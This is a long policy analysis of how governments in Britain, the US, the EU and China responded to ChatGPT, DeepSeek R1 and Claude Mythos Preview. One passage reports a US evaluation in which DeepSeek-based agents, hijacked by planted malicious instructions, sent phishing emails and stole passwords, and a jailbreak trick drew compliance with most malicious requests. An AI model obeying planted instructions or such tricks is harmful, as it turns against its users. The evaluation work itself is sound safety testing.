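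At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI promised to publish and follow frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable. These commitments were voluntary, like the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The Chinese government did not sign the Seoul declaration. That autumn the United States announced a network of safety institutes. Its members also included Australia, France and the European Union, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Japan, Canada and South Korea had announced their own institutes.

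The measures differed most in whether anybody had to obey them.

| | Start | What it could require | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | November 2023 | Nothing; companies give access voluntarily | Tests leading models before release |
| US institute | November 2023 | Nothing; its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came in August 2024 | Renamed and very small, but still has testing agreements |
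| US executive order | October 2023 | Reports on training and safety tests from developers of models beyond any then in existence | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | Transparency from all providers, and more from those whose models pose "systemic risk" | The European Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers |

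The European rules are the strongest of these measures. The original AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so it did not fit a chatbot with thousands of uses well. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose systems. Negotiators then proposed a stricter category for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold only a handful of models had reached. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

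A rivalry frame nearly kept these rules out of the act. France had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models in 2022, before ChatGPT. The French company Mistral then raised €105 million to build its own models. One of its founders, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the act could kill the company. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Kraus concludes that France's change of position is easier to understand in light of Mistral. The three countries' argument was a clear example of what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, but the act passed with the rules in it.

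### Chips, computers and money

Companies reacted to ChatGPT faster than any government did. Google's managers declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Elon Musk began planning his own AI company. This private rush gave governments more to regulate, but it also meant they could lose more by regulating.

Britain's largest commitment was around £900 million for a new supercomputer and a computing service for AI researchers, nine times what the taskforce received. The government announced it in the March 2023 budget, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. A supercomputer usually takes longer than that to plan, so ChatGPT was probably not the only reason. Sunak saw no conflict between the two commitments. In his June speech he listed the computing money as part of his "strategy for safe AI", and his institute received priority access to the new machines. Labour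 continued to pursue both competition and safety after 2024. In January 2025 it adopted an action plan to expand AI infrastructure and use, which also supported the institute's testing. In October 2026, the package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) again combined help for British AI companies with protection from threats.

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the controls cannot have been a response to it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that officials may have anticipated the release, but a simpler explanation is that they were already worried about China. A government commission had warned in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete in AI, and several people who later worked on the controls came from the same circle of experts.

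ChatGPT seems to have intensified this worry. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters found that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Transformer is not neutral, since its article argues that companies have oversold the race, but the administration later expanded the chip controls, which also suggests that the worry grew.

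The administration most preoccupied with reaching AGI before China also founded the American safety institute and ordered developers to report their tests. This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing AI as a rivalry prevents governments from creating safety bodies. The same belief may even have supported both the chip controls and the safety measures, because a government that thinks a technology could decide who dominates the world would also want to examine it before anyone releases it. But the safety measures were weaker. The chip controls were law and outlasted Biden, while the institute relied on goodwill and the reporting order lasted less than fifteen months.

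### China's rules for chatbots

In 2023 China was behind in the technology that had caused the shock. Baidu presented its answer to ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot, in March, and other Chinese companies soon followed. If governments put off regulation when they see a rival ahead, we would expect China to have waited until its companies had caught up.

Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet, published draft rules on 11 April, less than four weeks after Baidu's presentation. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must also take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and personal data, and keep minors from becoming dependent on their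 services. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities.

Whether the Measures count as safety depends on whose safety. They meet the definition of a safety body and pass the test for a danger frame, because officials were worried about what a chatbot might tell Chinese citizens, whether Baidu or OpenAI had built it. But much of the danger was to the Communist Party's control of information. A British tester who checks whether a model can help to make a virus and a Chinese official who checks whether it will criticise the Party are both looking for harmful output, but only the tester's work also protects people in other countries.

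The scope of the Measures also shows that Chinese regulators were thinking more about content than about accidents. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public. A company could build a very dangerous model for its own use without breaking them. Biden's order, by contrast, covered the training of a model, whether or not the developer released it. The exemption let Chinese developers keep trying to catch up, and the Measures also encourage them to develop their own algorithms and chips and to share computing power.

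The Measures are good evidence that a government can impose binding rules while its companies are behind, and Baidu's long wait to release ERNIE Bot shows that those rules slowed the company down. The Measures are weaker evidence that ChatGPT made Beijing afraid of AI. China already had rules for algorithms and computer-generated video, so it would probably have controlled any new medium that could reach millions of people.

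The race with America was also less of a state project than many in Washington assumed. Transformer finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If Beijing mainly wanted useful AI throughout the economy, a few months' delay in releasing chatbots would have seemed minor compared with keeping control of what they said.

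### Why this shock produced both

ChatGPT's American origin cannot explain much by itself. Washington did not feel secure, so a sense of security cannot explain why it was willing to regulate. The product was equally foreign to Britain, France and China, yet Britain founded a testing institute, France tried to protect its own company from regulation, and China wrote rules about content. The origin mattered more for what a safety body could do. Sunak could invite the heads of the leading companies to Downing Street and ask to test their models because the companies came from an allied country or, in DeepMind's case, from London. He could hardly have asked the same of a Chinese laboratory racing to overtake them.

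The explanation that AI's makers warned about it fits the British case best. Boris Johnson had told the United Nations in 2019 that AI might bring "pink-eyed terminators", and little policy followed. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the company heads jointly warned about AI, the government was still building for capability. It changed the taskforce's purpose only after those warnings. Nothing similar happened after Sputnik or the Fifth Generation announcement, when the people behind the technology were advertising it. But this is one sequence of events in one country, and the French government heard the same warnings and moved the other way. Some critics also distrusted the people giving the warnings. Byline Times (2023) drew attention to the ties that one of the taskforce's advisers, Paul Christiano, had to OpenAI, his former employer, and to effective altruism, a philanthropic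 movement many of whose members worry about AI.

ChatGPT was also the first of these shocks that ordinary people could try. Users could see it give made-up or offensive answers, and DSIT mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions and given biased advice. Such visible failures help to explain the Chinese Measures, which largely concern the content chatbots produce for users. They explain less about the British institute, whose priorities included biological weapons and loss of control. No user had seen these dangers, so the government had to rely on experts.

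The state of existing legislation probably influenced the form of each response. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act and China already had rules for algorithms, so both could regulate chatbots by building on existing work. Britain had just decided against new AI legislation. Sunak kept to that decision even while he warned of catastrophe, saying a week before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He could set up a research team with voluntary access without passing a law.

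## Did DeepSeek turn governments away from safety?

The American government turned away from AI regulation before DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed anyone in Washington. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 and revoked Biden's safety order on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. R1 then gave his officials a convenient argument for a decision they had already made. It probably influenced policy in narrower ways too, such as by giving the British and American testing institutes more foreign models to test.

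### What R1 showed

R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's weights under a licence that let anyone download and change them. According to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, three other Chinese laboratories announced models at about the same time and claimed they could match OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the releases, though it offered no evidence except the timing.

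The computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum, whom Froman quotes, thinks the shortage of good chips helped produce DeepSeek's advance. Without the best Nvidia hardware, DeepSeek's engineers programmed their chips at a very low level to get around limits on how fast data could move. They also let the model improve without human intervention through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. RUSI compared the $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

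Investors took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion altogether, some of which they regained later that week. According to RUSI, investors panicked because developers might need less computing power than expected and because American companies might face stronger Chinese competition. Only the second reason concerns a rival, so Nvidia's shares could also have fallen if a laboratory in California had found the same savings.

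### The argument over Sputnik

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and Trump donor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many commentators repeated the phrase. He also wanted the government to help American AI companies and loosen regulation (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge*, 2025).

RUSI saw few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek's release and the launch of Sputnik in 1957. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips that it bought before American export controls covered them in October 2023, and its founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. Western companies already knew many of its techniques, and because DeepSeek had published its models, they could copy the rest and apply more computing power. CSIS added that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek still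 depended on American-made hardware. It also pointed out that AI improves continuously, so no single release settles who is ahead.

These are good reasons to think that China had not overtaken the United States, but weaker reasons to reject the comparison, because a shock can change policy even when the fear behind it is exaggerated. Many Americans overestimated the Soviet lead in 1957 too. Congress still voted for new agencies, although spy-plane photographs gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the alarm.

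Most of the critics still saw a rivalry. CSIS wanted the United States to invest more heavily in AI infrastructure, encourage open models and rework its export controls, so that the next Chinese breakthrough would not be a real Sputnik moment. RUSI thought such a moment might arrive slowly, if Chinese companies used cheap AI throughout the economy while American companies concentrated on building larger models.

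Two critics outside government described a different problem in the New York Times. Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, argued that R1 undermined the largest technology companies' claim that America could stay ahead only by protecting them from competition. She compared them to Boeing, which the government had allowed to absorb its last American rival in 1997, and blamed the merger for some of the company's later safety problems. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thought that America could not regain its dominance, because the knowledge behind AI had already spread around the world. She wanted the country to prepare for the ways companies and governments might use AI to entrench their power. Her account comes closest to a danger frame, because her worry would apply equally to an American model.

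### What came before and what came after

Nearly everything that looks like a response to DeepSeek had a precedent.

| Date | Step | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's safety order | A promise in the Republican platform of July 2024 |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to remove barriers to AI and write an action plan | The revocation three days earlier |
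| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent | R1, public for a week |
| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris; the European Union announces InvestAI | The January order; a European programme of "AI factories" |
| 14 February | Britain renames its institute | An institute testing for weapons and cyber risks since 2023 |
| 9 April | The European Union publishes its AI Continent plan | The AI factories and InvestAI |
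| 3 June | The US institute becomes CAISI | An institute with testing agreements since 2024 |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | The January order, which set a deadline |
| 24 November | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | An Energy Department plan of 2024 for AI in science |
| December | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | A campaign in 2024 against a Californian safety bill |

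Biden had also been building for speed. On 14 January, six days before R1, he signed an order on the infrastructure that American companies would need to compete in AI. Trump replaced it in July with his own order, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. The two presidents disagreed much more about safety reporting than about data centres.

The order of 23 January is the basis of Trump's AI policy. Published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it mentions neither China nor DeepSeek, and Trump signed it before the market fell. He wanted to "retain global leadership" and to free AI from "ideological bias". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with these aims. The language implies a contest that the United States was already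 winning.

The repeal of Biden's order did not depend on R1, but it is still useful evidence about the strongest version of the claim, that a race leads governments to weaken safety bodies. The government gave up a real power when it stopped requiring developers to report their safety tests. Rivalry was part of the reason, as the talk of global leadership suggests, but so were a dislike of regulation and a suspicion that "safety" meant left-wing social policy.

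Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order which "hamstrung American AI companies". This is the clearest link between DeepSeek and the American turn away from regulation, but Sacks was justifying a decision Trump had already made.

### Vance in Paris

JD Vance's speech to the AI Action Summit on 11 February was the first major American statement on AI after the market fell. If R1 had changed the administration's thinking, it should have been prominent in the speech. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He called the United States the leader in AI and said the administration planned to keep it that way. He criticised European rules on privacy and online content,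 and said he suspected that large companies asked for safety regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

Vance came closest to mentioning DeepSeek when he warned about "cheap tech" that authoritarian regimes had subsidised and exported. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and he named no country. He may have expected his audience to think of R1. But his main argument, that regulation would strangle a promising industry, did not depend on R1, and he did not say that America had to catch up.

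### The AI Action Plan

The January order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and they published it one day late. The schedule was therefore not a response to the market fall, but officials wrote the plan after the fall and could take DeepSeek into account.

The plan is plainly about rivalry. Its introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and recalls that it won the space race. The recommendations, listed in AGORA's database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mention China several times. They say that American energy capacity has stagnated while "China has rapidly built out their grid". One heading is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and the agency CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking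 points". The text does not mention DeepSeek.

The plan's evaluations of Chinese models and its support for open models probably both reflect DeepSeek's success. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evaluations are clearly aimed at the growing popularity of Chinese models. The administration thought open models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value", and it had an obvious reason to want American ones after a Chinese open model had just spread around the world.

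This also fits the administration's idea of winning. Transformer reports that some of its senior officials doubted AGI was close, and Sacks said victory would mean a world running on American technology. By that standard, millions of foreign downloads of a Chinese model are a more serious loss than a point or two on a math test.

The plan also contains a good deal of safety work. DARPA was to lead a research programme with CAISI on understanding and controlling AI systems. CAISI was to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and any institution with federal research money was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration justified the evaluations partly on the grounds that American models were ahead, so their dangers were likely to show what foreign adversaries would soon have. Rivalry was thus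 a reason for safety testing, much as it had been for monitoring nuclear tests.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, was more clearly built for speed. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. It described a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. But the order came ten months after R1, did not cite DeepSeek as a reason, and built on ideas the department had been working on under Biden.

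### The campaign against state laws

Opponents of state AI laws used China as an argument well before R1. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, made a similar case against state laws in general, and by then its supporters could also point to DeepSeek.

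The argument failed in Congress. In July 2025, less than six months after the market fall, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. States, including Republican-governed Texas and Utah, kept passing AI laws.

Trump then turned to his own powers. In the Action Plan he had proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". His order of December 2025 was harsher. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) opens with American "dominance across many domains". The next month, the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. This is an unusual acceleration body, since it speeds up AI only by removing states' rules, and it fits the strongest version of the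 claim better than anything else the administration created. But Trump presented the December order as a continuation of the one he had signed on 23 January, before the market fell.

### Europe's money

On 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The AI Continent plan followed in April. Both favoured speed, but the Commission had already chosen the first sites for its smaller AI factories in December 2024, and a programme the size of InvestAI takes more than two weeks to prepare. R1 may have encouraged the Europeans more than it frightened them, because it was a sign that a latecomer with fewer chips could still compete.

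The same month, the Commission gave up its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. This nearly fits the strongest version of the claim, since a serious proposal for a safety rule was dropped while Europe was worrying about competitiveness. Kraus notes, however, that France had begun to question the directive well before Trump's election. The rules for general-purpose models also went ahead.

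### Two institutes with new names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he gave national security, crime and economic growth as his reasons, and did not mention China or DeepSeek. He said the institute's work would not change, but it would gain a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and would not study bias or freedom of speech. Kraus sees this exclusion as a retreat from a 2023 pledge to examine bias and misinformation. It may also have made the institute more acceptable to Washington, since Vance had just attacked work on both subjects, though the British government did not give this as a reason.

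Ten days later Kyle came closer to mentioning DeepSeek. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but said that Britain had to scrutinise every model "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He very likely had R1 in mind, since it was the most famous open model from outside America. If so, DeepSeek led the British government to give a safety body more work.

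Kyle also repeated Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI models might be dangerous even if no one misuses them. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and still describes its mission as understanding the risks of advanced AI.

The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the new CAISI a task outside the work of a safety institute, which was to help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI was also to assess "adversary AI systems", the use of foreign models, and the state of international competition, and to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models. Lutnick named neither China nor DeepSeek, but without them he would have had little reason to set these tasks in June 2025.

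Observers disagreed about what the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all." MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued and that the decision to keep it reflected support from both parties. Carvao is right about the language, and CAISI's later agreements to test unreleased American models support MacKenzie. Either could be right even if DeepSeek did not cause the change. Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation, as Trump and Vance had in January and February.

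### Bans and tests of a rival's model

Several governments responded to DeepSeek by restricting it. Within about two weeks of the market fall, Taiwan, Australia and Texas had barred it from government offices. Members of the US Congress wanted to limit its use because of security concerns, according to the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*.

These restrictions count as safety measures because they limit a technology, but the main concern was who owned it. Officials worried about data reaching China, and most had no objection to American chatbots. Seeing a shock as a rival's gain can therefore lead a government to restrict that rival's AI. Italy is an exception. Its data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but it had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so it was applying the same privacy concern to Chinese and American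 chatbots.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is harder to classify. In the NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the agency compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. It reported three main kinds of result:

- On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
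- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their way. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
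- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The first group measures a competitor, while the second is ordinary safety research that anyone building a product on DeepSeek would want to know, including a company in China. Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, so its warning served to protect American companies' market as well.

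CAISI's evaluations did more than advertise American AI. The following spring, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the best American models but cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. The finding on cost was unwelcome to an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI. The published evaluation covered capability and cost but left out the tests of hijacking and malicious requests that had been so damaging to DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI was still using the methods of a safety institute, but more of its work on DeepSeek was now about comparing it with American competitors.

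At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes presented a new safety organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as their counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations and has no regulatory powers, so its presentation weeks after R1's release is only modest evidence against the idea that success in a race makes a country careless. American rhetoric may have made such work harder. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai that July, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the Action Plan undercut people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

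### What the administration carried out

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked each of the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the reviewers could not verify anything about the other 33. The Wilson Center is sympathetic to the plan, but it warns that most of the evidence is guidance, calls for proposals and new programmes, which agencies can produce quickly.

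The government has therefore been slow to carry out its plan to accelerate AI. It had chosen sites for data centres on federal land and offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines. It had also received 78 applications to export packages of American AI, but had not yet publicly selected any. The review found no completed data centres or new power supplies that it could credit to the plan. Access to computing was a partial exception, since a national programme had helped more than 600 research teams.

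Testing made better progress. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and worked with the British institute on the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The review could not establish whether other agencies used the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure. On biological risks, it found no new way to enforce screening of DNA orders and no new system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers.

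### How much did DeepSeek change?

Kraus lists several causes of the wider retreat from safety among democratic governments, including Trump's election, lobbying by AI companies, growing evidence that AI was profitable, and competition with China, to which DeepSeek added. The retreat was visible in June 2025, when the leaders of the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", two years after they had begun work on a code of conduct for AI developers. But France had already changed course in 2023, too early for a Chinese model to have been the cause.

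American officials used R1 to justify turning away from safety, but it did not cause the turn. It is less clear whether R1 sped up the change. Official documents can leave out the real reasons for a policy, and R1 may have weakened opposition in ways that left no record. But the main deadline was set before the market fell, the large computing projects were already under way, and the Senate rejected the ban on state laws after months of talk about DeepSeek. The best evidence that R1 had an effect is how governments responded to Chinese models. Without R1, Trump would probably still have revoked Biden's order and written a plan to win the race, but CAISI might have had much less reason to focus on a Chinese company.

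## What happened in 2026, when a new model raised alarm about danger?

In April 2026 the Trump administration faced another capability shock, this time from an American company. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an apparent ability to find security flaws in the world's software, and let only selected organisations use it. Trump had also been president when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors fifteen months earlier, and China was still the main rival, so the two shocks are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how a government responds to a rival's gain and to a danger at home. After Mythos, officials drafted an order creating a programme to test powerful models before their release. Trump called off the signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same order, which leaves participation voluntary for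 companies.

### Why Mythos worried officials

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the maker or use it to break in. A model that finds flaws quickly can therefore help both defenders and attackers, and which group gets it first matters a lot.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting in April. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks understood the risks. Bessent called Mythos "very powerful" and said that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber then added to the concern in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), so officials could not treat the problem as limited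 to one company.

Bessent's worry belongs to the danger frame because the model that alarmed him was owned by his own country's industry. He was also not simply repeating a friendly company's claims, since the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Earlier in the year, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

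The rivalry between the United States and China had continued. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The gap had been about as small just after R1.

The president and the rival were the same in both cases, but the type of shock and the political pressure on the president were different. R1 showed that a competitor could do cheaply what American models already did, whereas Mythos showed an ability that could cause damage. Congressional elections were also due in November 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the administration's new tone to the elections as well as to Mythos, since AI had become unpopular with voters.

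### The ceremony that Trump called off

The administration could already test unreleased models through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, which by then included Google, Microsoft and xAI (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The AI Action Plan had given CAISI this kind of work before Mythos was publicly known.

The draft order of May would have built on these agreements. A developer could have asked the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities passed a threshold the National Security Agency (NSA) would set using classified tests. The developer could then have given the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners" that the two sides chose together. All of this would have been voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein,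 2026) describes the draft as about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be, and notes that most of it concerned the government's own computers.

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

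David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser but still advised the president informally, seems to have played a large part in this. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he phoned Trump that morning without other officials knowing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, drawing on Politico, says they spoke the previous evening. In both accounts, he made much the same argument, that a review could slow American companies and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. He reportedly added that the companies were already cooperating.

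The Washington Times (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump before the cancellation. According to the Miami Herald, both had reservations about vetting models and critics warned of harm to the economy, while OpenAI reportedly favoured the idea. It is not clear what Musk and Zuckerberg told Trump, or whether they mentioned China. Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI examine its models, so he may have objected more to the new process than to testing.

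Some people gave reasons for the postponement that had nothing to do with China. Several chief executives could not attend the signing, according to sources quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). This can hardly have been the main reason, since Trump later signed the order in private. Another source told reporters that the president "just hates regulation". That is harder to rule out, because someone who dislikes regulation will find the China argument convenient. In a post on X quoted by CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Sacks combined opposition to regulation with the race argument. He called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation and said that winning the race meant clearing away bureaucratic hurdles.

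Even so, the cancellation is more direct evidence than anything that followed DeepSeek that seeing AI as a race with China affects safety policy. Trump revoked Biden's safety order in January 2025, before R1 alarmed anyone in Washington. In May 2026 he stopped a particular safety measure and said the same day that he did so because of competition with China.

Trump's reasoning also conflicts with Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Trump believed that America was ahead and concluded that it should avoid anything that might slow it down. A government can apparently use the race as an argument against safety whether it thinks it is winning or losing.

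Some officials, reportedly including Bessent, took the risk seriously and wanted the order signed. Days before the planned ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing compulsory for the most advanced models. At a briefing on 19 May, Vice President Vance tried to accommodate both sides by saying that the president wanted to win the race against every other country and also to protect people.

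### From ninety days to thirty

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to officials quoted in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an article republished by the University of Georgia. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost identical to the leaked draft.

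| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep leading the world in AI without burdensome regulation, while dealing with new security concerns | Same |
| Government computers | Agencies start strengthening their defences within 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury forms it with other agencies; companies join voluntarily | Same |
| Which models count | The NSA's director decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability | Same |
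| Role of the Commerce Department | Agencies consult the director of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI | They consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through that director |
| Government access to a model | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before other trusted partners receive it | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Same |
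| Licensing | This part of the order authorises no compulsory licence or approval | Same |
| Crime | Prosecutors give priority to hacking with AI | Same |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, finds the same two notable differences, in the length of access and in the role of the Commerce Secretary. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, considers only the difference in length of access significant.

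Some news reports made the retreat look larger than it was. Defense One described the signed order as forbidding agencies to impose licences, as though this were new. The clause was already in the draft, and it is weaker than a ban. It only prevents anyone from using this part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, so Congress could still create one.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the licensing clause to Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser. If that is right, they had secured it before Trump cancelled the signing. Axios also reports that Sacks limited the framework to advanced models and kept it voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. The draft already had both features, so he may have been defending them against late demands. The only concession that clearly came after 21 May was the shorter period of access.

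The importance of this concession is debatable. Both versions set only a maximum, so a company could offer two days, or none, under either. The period also ends when other trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before public release. Several reports wrongly described it as the last 30 days before public release. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the change a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had won the dispute over the delay but lost overall, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

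On the other hand, a short review period is hard for a small agency to meet. The German Marshall Fund puts CAISI's full-time staff at between 20 and 30, and says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200. A new government programme to hire technical experts had taken on only ten by late May, according to Defense One. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every model even in 90 days, because companies had recently released six within three months. They also accepted that a 90-day review would put companies that took part at a real disadvantage, because they would release their models later than those that did not. A 30-day limit reduces that disadvantage and makes companies more likely to take part, but it leaves less time to find a serious problem.

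*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. They did not treat it as an advantage for China. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA's director has wide discretion over which models qualify, and that the government could use this discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

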